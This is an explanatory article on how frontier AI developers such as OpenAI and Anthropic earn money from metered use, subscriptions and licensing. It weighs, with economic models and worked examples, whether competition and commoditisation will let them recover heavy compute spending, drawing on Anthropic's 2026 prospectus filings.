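# Expected licensing revenue from future AI models and its effect on investment

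## The claim that spending now buys licence income later

Companies that develop large AI models have to hire researchers, buy or rent chips and sign for data-centre space, often years ahead. Customers start paying only when a finished model does something they want. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no older business to cover those costs, so both depend on investors who expect future models to earn a great deal. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, sets out that expectation in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026). She describes a business that earns mainly from subscriptions and usage fees, and expects other kinds of contract as models move into drug discovery, energy systems and financial modelling: "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." IP is intellectual property,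 such as patents, and outcome-based pricing means charging for a result, such as a resolved customer query, instead of for use.

OpenAI had no plan for licence income in 2019. At a public event that spring, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, who ran the company, whether it planned to license its technology or customise algorithms for clients. Altman replied that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue", as Merchant recounts in *AI Generated Business* (2024). He added that OpenAI had told its investors it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return.

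Friar describes a loop in which spending turns into income. Computing capacity lets researchers train better models, better models make better products, more people use and pay for those products, and the revenue buys more capacity. She supports this account with three years of figures. Capacity is the electrical power the computers draw, in gigawatts, and revenue is annualised, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

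| Year | Computing capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar takes the match to mean that capacity limits revenue, and believes that more capacity would have brought in customers faster. That may well be right, but the columns would look much the same if OpenAI had bought capacity to meet demand it expected. They also leave out what the capacity cost.

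The loop also has a long lag. Friar wrote that OpenAI must commit to capacity years in advance, and that it tries to limit the risk by releasing money in stages as demand appears. By September 2026 she was telling a podcast audience that her team was already working on the years 2030 to 2035 and had to pay for them today, according to 赵, in *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*. The computing target OpenAI gave investors rose from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

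### How a developer earns money today

Most business customers pay by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. A company connects its software to the model, and the developer counts the tokens that go in and come out. At an invented price of $5 per million tokens, a firm that gets through 200 million a day pays $1,000 a day. About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, roughly 80 per cent, came from enterprise customers paying by use, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. (An S-1 is the prospectus that a company files before selling shares to the American public.)

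Subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use the model. Anthropic's basic paid plan costs $20 a month (InterCapital, *Meet the father of Claude*). OpenAI also sells subscriptions to individuals and teams, and funds a free version through advertising and shopping. Anthropic sells no advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Advertising income isn't licence revenue, because it comes from advertisers rather than from the people using the model.

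Larger customers may sign an enterprise agreement in addition to paying for usage. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been steering them towards multi-year deals they cannot cancel, in which the customer commits to a minimum spend in exchange for cheaper tokens. Much of its revenue comes from customers who have made no such commitment and can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

A customer can also buy the model through a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Google's, which adds the charge to a bill the customer already pays. This channel supplied 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The platforms took a cut of about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025, according to a Reuters calculation that 龙 cites in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

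All of this is licence revenue in the broad sense of income from letting others use a model without selling it. In the narrow sense, licence revenue comes only from negotiated agreements and royalties, such as a share of what a customer earns from a drug that the model helped to find. Friar's prediction concerns the narrow kind, and OpenAI has moved some way towards it, judging by Efrati's report, *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries*. Anthropic, however, told prospective investors that usage fees would remain the great majority of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”* (2026). For now, then, most of the money that investors are counting on is from metered use, and the case for the spending has to hold for metered use even if royalties never arrive.

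### What the reported figures mean

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before research, sales and administration. If a developer takes $100 in fees and spends $30 on inference (running a trained model to answer requests), its gross margin is 70 per cent, whatever it spent on training. People sometimes use a cruder ratio instead. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, but Sacra, a research firm, cautions that this does not establish a gross margin, because the spending covers more than customers' requests.

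Resale makes the two companies' revenue and margins harder to compare because they account for it differently, though neither method is wrong. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the platform's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, as Axios explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). If the cut is $16, OpenAI's method would give revenue of $84. The gross margin also differs, because Anthropic counts the cut as a sales and marketing expense. If serving the customer costs $30, the margin is 70 per cent by Anthropic's method and 64 per cent by OpenAI's. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching would lower its total revenue by 6 to 10 per cent, which fits a 16 per cent cut on about half of sales.

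Annualised revenue measures the current pace of sales, not money booked or promised. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. A company with $1 billion of recent usage fees and $200 million of monthly subscriptions would report $15.4 billion. When sales are rising, this method gives a figure well above booked revenue. Anthropic's figure at the end of October 2026 was about $81 billion, while four times its booked revenue for the September quarter comes to about $68 billion. The gap can be wider over a whole year. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was over $20 billion by Friar's figure, but it booked $13.07 billion during the year, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion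 doing it*.

Contracted revenue is money that customers have committed to pay. Companies report the part they have not yet earned as "remaining performance obligations". If a customer signs a three-year agreement with a $30 million minimum and has used $8 million of it, the company reports the remaining $22 million. The figure excludes spending without a commitment, even from a customer that spends $30 million a year and has never missed a month.

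Quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed level of performance. Suppose last year's best model reviewed a contract for $1. This year a small model reviews it equally well for 10 cents, and the newest large model costs $1.20. The price of the best model has risen by 20 per cent, but the quality-adjusted price of the review has fallen by 90 per cent. When people disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper or more expensive, often one side is quoting the best model's price and the other the quality-adjusted price. The steep fall in token prices is a fall in quality-adjusted price.

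### Four premises

The case for spending now rests on four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. Future models will be worth much more to customers than present ones.
2. The developer can charge well above the cost of serving those customers.
3. That margin will last long enough to repay the cost of development.
4. Spending now is necessary to be among the sellers.

赵 reports Friar asking why a customer would refuse to pay $12,000 for an AI tool that lets one engineer, who costs $250,000 a year, produce the output of three. The extra output would cost $500,000 in salaries, but the seller collects $12,000, or 2.4 per cent of that. The example makes a strong case for buying the tool, but it doesn't show how much of the tool's value the developer can capture.

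The second premise is that AI companies can capture more of the value their models create. One way is outcome-based pricing. Hoffman argues in *AI Is changing the price of work* (2026) that AI companies will want a direct share of the new business they make possible. Another way is to persuade customers to look past the token price. Friar has proposed a measure called "useful intelligence per dollar", described in Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value*, which counts the full cost of a finished task, including retries and human checking. Suppose a model costs 10 cents a task and fails one time in five, and each failure costs $5 of somebody's time. The real cost is $1.10 a task. A model that costs 60 cents a task and fails one time in fifty has a real cost of 70 cents, so it is the better buy even though its maker charges six times as much per task. Axios adds that OpenAI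 stands to gain from this measure, since its models are among the most expensive.

The third premise is about time, and a little algebra makes it exact. A model repays its development cost *D* if

*D* ≤ Σ (*p*ₜ − *c*ₜ) *q*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

where *p*ₜ is the price in year *t*, *c*ₜ the cost of serving one unit, *q*ₜ the number of units sold and *r* the yearly return that investors require. The last term shrinks later income: at 15 per cent a year, a dollar due in five years counts for about 50 cents. OpenAI seems to be taking this seriously. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, has made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding aim, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, reports.

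Ignoring discounting, a model that costs $10 billion to develop, costs $3 a unit to serve and sells a billion units a year at $10 each would earn $7 billion a year and recover its development cost in about 17 months. If a rival released an equally good model after six months and pushed the price down to $4, the developer would have earned $3.5 billion by then. At the same volume, it would now earn $1 billion a year and need another six and a half years to recover the rest. If the lower price quadrupled the number of units sold, it would need about another 20 months. The payback time depends heavily on how soon the rival arrives and how much more people buy when the price drops.

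The fourth premise is the reason to spend now rather than later. Capacity takes years to build, and buying it late is expensive. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors it pays significantly more for computing power under short-term commitments than under multi-year ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own research, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. If so, a developer that stops investing for a year may fall more than a year behind.

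### The commoditisation view

Commoditisation happens when rival products become such close substitutes that their price falls towards the cost of supply. People who expect this to happen to AI models can still believe that future models will be enormously valuable and that nobody can sell them without spending heavily now. In the strongest form of their view, both are true, but developers can't charge well above cost for long enough to recover that spending.

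Buyers won't pay what a job is worth if someone else will do it equally well for less. Friar's $12,000 tool may replace $500,000 of salaries, but if a rival offers the same tool for $4,000, the price will fall to about $4,000, however much the tool saves in salaries.

Rivals can have this effect with models that are only good enough for the job, and as models improve, those below the best can do more jobs. Executives told Axios that they increasingly send everyday tasks to the cheapest model that can do them and keep frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available, for the most demanding work. Some were trying open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that any company with the hardware can run and sell them. A company that hosts such a model has no development cost to recover, so it can stay in business while charging little more than the cost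 of chips and electricity. Hu (2026) reports in *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source* that Friar's answer, in September 2026, was that OpenAI was undercutting open-source rivals on cost. That could mean that OpenAI serves its models more cheaply than anyone else can, but it also means that OpenAI is competing on price.

On this view, heavy spending doesn't solve the developer's problem and may make it worse. If all developers must fund the next model to stay in the market, they will all do so, and will release similar models at about the same time. Customers then get most of the benefit through lower quality-adjusted prices. Royalties would have the same problem, because a drug company asked for a share of its sales can go to a rival developer that charges only a usage fee.

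The two sides therefore disagree about how much work will continue to need the best model and how much customers lose by switching providers. If a large share of spending always goes to the best models, a lead of a few months could be extremely valuable, and high switching costs would prolong the advantage.

Each kind of evidence bears on some premises more than others. Usage data and customers' bills bear on value. Company accounts bear on the margin, as do royalty precedents, which record the share of customers' gains that sellers have captured in other industries. Quality-adjusted prices and the history of software and cloud computing bear mostly on how long a margin lasts. Contracts signed by customers also bear on duration, while those signed by developers indicate how strongly each developer believes it has to spend now. Economic theory gives the conditions under which a margin can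 survive. Share prices and forecasts combine all four premises into one number, so they indicate how confident investors are but not which premise that confidence rests on.

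## What economic theory says about keeping the gains from a better model

### How a rival caps the price

Suppose a customer values a task at $10 when the leading model does it and at $8 when a rival's model does it, because the rival's model makes more mistakes. Each model costs $1 to run on the task. If the rival charges $1, the customer gains $7 by using its model. The leader must offer at least the same gain, so it can charge no more than $3. Of the $10 in value, the customer keeps $7, $1 pays for computing and the leader earns $2.

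That $2 is the gap in quality between the two models. If the rival improves until its work is worth $9.50, the cap drops to $1.50 and the leader's margin to 50 cents, even though the leader's own model is as good as it was before. In general

*p* ≤ *c*ᵣ + (*v* − *v*ᵣ)

where *p* is the leader's price, *v* is what its work is worth to the customer, and *c*ᵣ and *v*ᵣ are the rival's cost and the worth of the rival's work.

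Only the difference in worth between the two models matters. If both improve so much that the task is worth $100 with one and $98 with the other, the cap is still $3. Future models could therefore be worth ten times as much to customers, as the first premise of the spending case requires, without raising anyone's margin. A cost advantage raises the margin just as a quality advantage does. A leader that serves the task for 40 cents while the rival still pays $1 earns an extra 60 cents. If OpenAI can serve its models more cheaply than the hosts of open-weight models can, it has a margin even where the models are equally good.

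A rival can push down a provider's prices without winning any of its customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that cheap model releases limit what closed providers can charge for a given quality "even in the absence of user migration". *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gets a similar result from a model of bargaining. A business in that model pays its provider a lower fee when it could switch to another provider or run an open-weight model than when its only alternative is to stop using AI.

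The same paper notes an exception when the rival is short of computing capacity. Taking on one more customer may then cost the rival far more than serving its existing ones, and *c*ᵣ in the formula is the cost of that extra customer. If that cost rises from $1 to $4, the leader in the first example can charge $6. A shortage of chips therefore protects margins. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect this protection to be temporary, because builders are adding capacity and researchers keep finding ways to use less of it. They mention that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, instead expects scarcity to keep gross margins high.

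### Identical models leave the development cost unpaid

When two models are equally good and cost the same to serve, competition pushes the price down to the cost of serving. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Suppose two developers have each spent $10 billion on a model and can each serve a unit for $3. If both charge $5, either can take the whole market by charging $4.99. The other then charges $4.98, and the cuts continue until the price reaches $3. At that price, both cover their running costs but recover none of the $10 billion they each spent.

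Both need the money, but the development cost is the same whatever price they now set, so it gives neither of them a reason to turn down a sale at $3.01. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) also models competing AI providers as developing their tools first and setting prices afterwards. Customers in the model can subscribe to several providers, but because the tools are identical, they do best to send all their usage through the plan with the lowest usage price.

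Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought the market of November 2024 was close to this. On a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers, the top model beat the second about 55 per cent of the time and the fourth about 58 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led by a wide margin a little over a year earlier, but by November 2024, 16 developers had passed it. Korinek and Vipra also cite observers who believed that prices barely covered running costs. Those observers were guessing from outside, and Korinek and Vipra concede that this is hard to tell in a young industry.

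Narayanan and Kapur make the same argument for 2026, and think that selling access to models meets Bertrand's conditions unusually well. Frontier models behave alike, and customers can see this from hundreds of public benchmarks. Developers spend similar sums, can serve customers anywhere and can change their prices at any time, and software that routes requests among providers makes switching easy. They calculate that if the net margin is 5 per cent, recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of infrastructure spending over five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's present output.

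The 5 per cent margin is Narayanan and Kapur's assumption, which they call generous by airline standards. Even at 25 per cent, the required revenue would be $3.2 trillion to $6.4 trillion a year. They acknowledge that Bertrand's model assumes a single round of pricing and no switching costs. In a market that lasts for years, sellers who watch each other's prices can learn to stop undercutting. Narayanan and Kapur doubt this will happen with AI, because sellers of models slightly below the frontier would undercut any tacit agreement at the top.

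A developer that expected the Bertrand outcome, with an identical rival and a price of $3, would not have spent the $10 billion. Developers that do invest must expect their models to differ from their competitors' models, or expect some competitors to drop out.

### Two models of unequal quality

*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models firms that decide whether to enter a market, then how good a product to make, then what to charge. Every customer prefers better quality, but richer customers will pay more for it, and each buys one unit or none. Production costs nothing, so all revenue is profit.

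If two firms choose the same quality, they compete the price down to zero. If they choose different qualities, both make money, and the better firm makes more. The surprising part is that the weaker firm gains when the better product gets better still, because the two then compete less fiercely on price. When the qualities are fairly close, the revenues are

leader: ((2*b* − *a*)/3)² × (*u*₂ − *u*₁)/*u*₂

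follower: ((*b* − 2*a*)/3)² × (*u*₂ − *u*₁)/*u*₁

where incomes run evenly from *a* to *b*, *u*₂ is the leader's quality and *u*₁ the follower's. Take incomes from 1 to 3, with quality of 2.5 for the leader, 2 for the follower and 1 for going without. The leader earns 0.56 and the follower 0.03. If the follower improves to 2.4, the leader's revenue drops to 0.11 and the follower's to less than 0.005. Catching up has cost both of them at least 80 per cent of their income. The leader serves five-sixths of the customers in both cases, so a developer could keep its market share while its revenue collapsed.

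If a third firm enters, whichever firm has the lowest quality earns nothing, so all three choose the best quality they can reach and the price falls to zero. A third firm that foresees this will stay out if entry costs anything. The limit of two sellers comes from Shaked and Sutton's assumption that the richest customer has between two and four times the income of the poorest. With a wider range of incomes, more sellers can survive. AI customers range from students to investment banks, so the market should have room for several tiers of model. But Shaked and Sutton couldn't establish that firms would spread out across the tiers when there are more than two firms.

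Their follower also chooses to be second best, which leading AI developers show little sign of doing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) offers one reason. Developers that turn spending into capability in similar ways tend to invest in similar capabilities, if small differences between them don't set off large reactions. Shared evaluations also pull them in the same direction. They can end up close together even though each would earn more if they were further apart.

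AI developers have been spending more each year, even though one might expect competition to discourage it. In *Power Couple?* (2026), where two developers choose the capability of their models and then their prices, competition lowers the return to extra capability.

### Research budgets that grow with the market

Sutton's later work explains how firms can spend heavily and still earn weak profits. A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover by leaving the market. Some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory, are exogenous, meaning that technology determines them. Others, such as research and advertising, are endogenous, because the firm decides how much to spend on making customers prefer its product.

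If the sellers in a market split $40 billion of gross profit equally each year, and each has to spend $10 billion a year on development, up to four sellers can cover their costs. If gross profit doubles and each seller's development costs stay the same, up to eight can.

Now suppose most customers choose the best model. With $80 billion of gross profit to share, four sellers clear $10 billion each. One of them could raise its development budget from $10 billion to $30 billion, win three-quarters of the gross profit and clear $30 billion. The other three would share the remaining $20 billion and lose money. Suppose one of them matches the new budget and the other two give up. The market has doubled and the number of sellers has halved, but the two remaining sellers each take in $40 billion, spend $30 billion and clear $10 billion, no more than before. Either can then raise its budget again.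 The escalation stops when budgets approach $40 billion, which leaves hardly any profit.

A market with two sellers can be as unprofitable as one with eight. How far firms escalate their research spending depends on what Sutton called the escalation parameter. A review of his *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) quotes him describing it as the extent to which a firm can raise demand by outspending its rivals on research. If customers barely notice the resulting improvement, a market can stay full of small sellers however large it grows.

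Evidence from other industries mostly supports Sutton. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that markets with endogenous sunk costs have a higher minimum level of concentration than other markets, and that this minimum falls more slowly as the market grows. Ellickson, in *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, studied the grocery trade, which is known for thin margins. The paper divided nearly all of the United States into 51 markets and found that four to six firms made most of the sales in each, regardless of its size. Larger markets had more firms, but the extra ones were small, low-quality stores.

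Korinek and Vipra apply similar reasoning to AI. Training costs a great deal, adapting a model to a particular use costs less, and answering a request costs very little, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly, where one seller can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra don't say whether it or training costs will grow faster. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue also grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Friar's figures. If the gross profit of the whole market kept pace with training costs, the number of developers it could support would hardly change.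 *Power Couple?* has a similar threshold for market size, below which only one of two developers remains.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body that studies economic policy, calls the market highly oligopolistic. But it also reports that the number of developers offering the best quality for the price rose from two to eight in three years, and that each kept its place for only a few months. This is roughly the pattern we would expect while escalation is still going on.

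Losses at this stage don't rule out large profits later. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years in the hope of outlasting their rivals and charging monopoly prices. Those platforms had a strong network effect, since each new user made the service more useful to the others. A ChatGPT user gets little direct benefit from others joining, so there is less reason to expect one AI developer to dominate the market.

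### Customers who find it costly to leave

A company can keep profiting from a lead after losing it if customers find it hard to switch. The economist Paul Klemperer worked out the effects of these switching costs in the 1980s. In the opening example, suppose switching to the rival would cost the customer $2 a task in rewriting software, testing it again and retraining staff. The most the leader can charge then rises from $3 to $5, and it can still charge $3.50 when the quality gap has narrowed to 50 cents.

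Sellers expect to earn more from customers once switching costs set in, so they compete to sign them beforehand. If a captive customer will bring in an extra $2 a task over 1,000 tasks, it is worth offering up to $2,000 in discounts to sign that customer. If every seller does this, the discounts can use up the entire later gain. Switching costs are most valuable to a developer that signs customers while it is ahead, because a rival would then have to offer a much bigger discount to win them.

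Switching costs also make low prices hard to interpret. A seller that charges everyone the same must choose between a high price, which earns more from existing customers, and a low one, which attracts new customers. New customers matter more in a fast-growing market. Low token prices could therefore mean that models have become interchangeable, or that developers are trying to attract customers they intend to charge more later.

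*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models this over two periods. A developer licenses its model to a business, and in the second period a newcomer offers an alternative. The more the business uses the first model, the more its developer learns about serving that customer, and the harder it is for the newcomer to compete. A low opening fee encourages use, so it works as an investment in keeping the customer. Openness, meaning how much the developer lets others see and build on, helps the newcomer by making its offer more attractive. In one version, the newcomer must also pay a fixed cost to enter, so it stays out unless it would both win the customer and earn enough to cover that cost.

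Narayanan and Kapur expect models to sell at close to cost and developers to make their money on products built on top of them. They hope switching costs will keep those products profitable. An assistant that has absorbed a company's documents, habits and procedures is much harder to replace than a model that answers one request at a time. Staff get used to how one product works, and some become attached to its personality, as OpenAI discovered when users made it bring back GPT-4o. Buyers can't easily check the quality of writing or advice, so they may prefer a trusted name to a lower price.

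Narayanan and Kapur expect large companies to resist lock-in by insisting on being able to move their data elsewhere, and much of that data sits in other firms' software anyway. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* discusses MCP, a shared standard for connecting models to other programs, which also makes it easier to switch providers. But the paper notes that applications using MCP still handle model choice, log-ins and the user interface in ways that partly depend on the provider. Overall, it predicts commodity-like prices for the core service and lasting profits in the services around it. Usage data would be needed to show how often customers actually switch.

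### Who else takes a share

Besides rivals and customers, firms that control what an inventor needs to reach the market can take the gains. In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that inventors often lose out to other firms, and that the outcome depends on how easily others can copy the invention and who controls the complementary assets. These assets are whatever else it takes to bring the product to customers, such as factories, sales networks and repair services. The British company EMI, for example, developed the CT scanner but lost the market to firms that included General Electric, which already knew how to sell and service equipment in hospitals.

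Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's two ideas to generative AI, and expect tight control over complementary assets to produce a concentrated market. A developer that owned those assets would benefit, but many belong to other companies. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* places much of the power upstream, with the few firms that can make advanced chips. Downstream, Google and Microsoft can add AI to office software that businesses already pay for, and Narayanan and Kapur note that this makes the extra cost to the customer look like zero. Cloud platforms already bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue and keep a cut of it. On Teece's account, such arrangements would matter less if nobody could copy the model, because the developer could choose among partners who needed it.

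A developer's income also depends on how its customers compete with one another. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models firms that adapt a provider's model with their own data and then compete. If they compete harder on quality, the provider always gains, because they pay for more adaptation and more use of the model. If they compete harder on price, they may spend less on adaptation, and where competition on quality is already strong, the drop in spending is large enough to reduce the provider's profit. This differs from an ordinary supply chain, where one would expect a manufacturer to benefit from a price war among its retailers.

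### Why metering avoids Coase's problem

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase described why even a seller with no rivals can have trouble keeping up the price of a good that lasts. Suppose one customer would pay $10 for a permanent copy of a model, another would pay $4, and copies cost nothing to make. The seller would like to charge the first customer $10 and then drop the price to $4 for the second. But the first customer expects the price to drop and will wait, unless having the model early is worth at least $6. Coase argued that if customers are patient enough, a monopolist may have to charge little more than cost from the start.

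Renting solves most of the problem, and metered use is a form of renting. A customer uses up tokens as it buys them, so waiting a year for cheaper ones means leaving this year's contracts unreviewed. The developer is also less tempted to cut its price, because a cut that brings in the $4 customer reduces what the $10 customer pays every month from then on. A seller of permanent copies has already collected the $10, so a later cut doesn't reduce what it earns from that customer.

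Some of the difficulty remains where customers make long commitments. A firm that expects better or cheaper models next year will hesitate to sign a three-year contract at this year's price, and may put off a costly automation project until it sees the new models. Selling permanent copies for a one-off fee would bring back the full problem.

### How a seller without close rivals would set its prices

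Most formal work on model pricing assumes a single seller, so it describes how much a developer could collect without competition. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, consider customers with many different tasks whose value the seller can't see. Under a common way of modeling how tokens turn into useful work, a single index can still sum up a customer's entire demand. The seller can then offer a menu of plans, each with an upfront fee and a price per token, and customers reveal their demand by the plan they pick.

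In one worked example, the index runs from 0 to 1 and the seller doesn't serve anyone below one-third. For everyone else, the formulas give the following plans, with fees measured in the same units as customers' value.

| Demand index | Price per token as a multiple of cost | Upfront fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

The heaviest users get tokens at cost, and the seller makes all its profit on them from a separate fee. Lighter users pay a small fee and a high price per token, which stops heavy users from choosing the lighter users' plan. So a low token price doesn't necessarily mean a low profit.

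Bergemann and colleagues also compare this seller with one that can control how many tokens go to each task. The seller with that control earns about a tenth more in the example. The size of the gain depends on the assumptions, but the example suggests that a developer could lose far more to a close rival than it would gain from charging task by task.

*How should AI be priced?* (2026), a summary of this work from the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE), compares the theory with actual prices. Subscriptions fit quite well, since heavier users buy bigger plans and tend to pay less per token. But software developers mostly pay a flat rate per token, with no upfront fee or volume discount. TSE attributes this to providers putting adoption ahead of immediate profit. However, a provider under heavy pressure from rivals would also struggle to charge an upfront fee, so the flat rate is weak evidence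 that low prices are a choice. Anthropic has recently offered cheaper tokens in return for a minimum spend, which is closer to what the theory predicts for a profit-maximising seller.

TSE also examines what happens when a cheap open-source model arrives. Customers with simple needs switch to it, and those with the most demanding work stay with their current provider. The provider has to cut its prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between the two. The price cap described earlier applies here too, but customers differ in how much they value better quality. The same gap in quality may be worth a few cents to one customer and thousands of dollars to another, so a provider can lose its pricing power over most of the market but keep it over customers with the most demanding work.

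### Spending on products nobody has designed yet

Much of the money goes to research whose eventual product is unknown. In finance theory, such spending buys an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later.

Suppose a developer pays 10 now for research. If it succeeds, which has a probability of 0.25, the developer can invest another 50 and get a product worth 150 to it. If it fails, the developer stops. Ignoring discounting, the expected gain is

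0.25 × (150 − 50) − 10 = 15

The project has a three in four chance of failing but is still worth funding. In 2019 Altman had no idea how OpenAI would earn money, and by this reasoning that alone wasn't a good argument against investing. Greater uncertainty can even increase the expected gain. Halving the chance of success and doubling the prize would raise it to 21.25, because the developer can abandon the project if it fails and keep all of the larger prize if it succeeds.

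Now suppose that whenever the developer succeeds, a rival succeeds equally well, and competition cuts the product's value to the developer from 150 to 60. The option then loses money:

0.25 × (60 − 50) − 10 = −7.5

The chance of technical success is the same as before, and customers may be better off. The two sides of the dispute over spending may therefore disagree only about how often a rival will also succeed. If that happens in a fraction *q* of the developer's successes, the expected gain is 15 − 22.5*q*, and the project breaks even when *q* is two-thirds. Since ideas spread quickly between AI developers and most are trying similar things, one developer's success makes a rival's more likely.

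The option is valuable because the developer can decide later whether to spend the 50. If it had to commit the full 60 at the start, it would expect to lose 22.5 even with no rival. If it had to promise 30 of the 50 in advance, payable whether or not the research worked, it would expect to lose 7.5, the same loss as when a rival always succeeds. OpenAI says it tries to release money in stages, which preserves the option. A developer that signs for capacity years ahead gives up part of the option in return for a lower price or for capacity it could not otherwise get.

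### The size and duration of the gap

All of these arguments depend on how much better the leading model is and how long it stays ahead, and theory can't determine either.

Economists disagree even about whether the gap between the leading developer and its rivals is likely to widen. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which a developer uses a better model to build the next one faster, and so pulls further ahead, as long as progress doesn't become harder too quickly. Anthropic is betting on this loop with its plan to speed up its research with AI. Narayanan and Kapur think it highly implausible that any developer will pull away like this, and expect the frontier to stay competitive. Customer data could also widen a lead, but Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that it can favour the firm that is behind if each extra batch of data adds less than the one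 before. Silicon Continent accepts that learning from customers may work for coding, but is more doubtful about industries such as machine tools, where customers keep control of their data.

The gap is hard to estimate even for existing models, because benchmark scores don't measure how much customers would pay. A model whose answers people prefer 55 per cent of the time may be worth nothing extra for drafting emails, but a good deal more for work in which every mistake takes an engineer an afternoon to fix.

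## What customers and developers have signed for

Most of the large contracts in AI will outlast every model now on sale. Nobody knows how good later models will be or what they will sell for, so the terms of each contract determine who pays if those models fall short of expectations. The fullest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed on 26 October, and its two November amendments. These filings cover customers' commitments to Anthropic and Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers.

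### $13.8 billion coming in, $900.9 billion going out

Anthropic had $13.8 billion of remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue not yet recognised) on 30 September 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The amendment of 2 November put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, including some signed after 30 September. The amendment of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of these commitments are for computing. The contracted revenue is about 1.5 per cent of either total.

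The payments are heaviest before 2031. The averages below follow from the newer figures.

| Period | Total due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic owes $451.6 billion through the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. Its sales in the September quarter annualized to about $68 billion, and it spent 58 cents of each dollar of sales on computing. If that ratio held, payments of $117 billion a year would require annual revenue of about $200 billion, roughly three times the current rate.

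Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that if the company buys too little capacity, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not have the revenue to pay. EconoTimes reports that he said Anthropic decides what to sign by planning around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it thinks it has about a nine in ten chance of beating. If Anthropic still works this way, its managers must think that even a poor outcome would leave them with a far larger business than today's. This is good evidence of what they believe, but their estimate of the 10th percentile could be wrong.

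Anthropic also held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. That would cover almost twice the first year's payments, so if sales fell short, its investors would bear the first losses.

### Why 1.5 per cent isn't a sales forecast

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay as they go, so low contracted revenue does not imply low future sales. Similarly, a supermarket chain may sign 20-year leases on its shops and expect customers to come, even though none has promised to buy anything.

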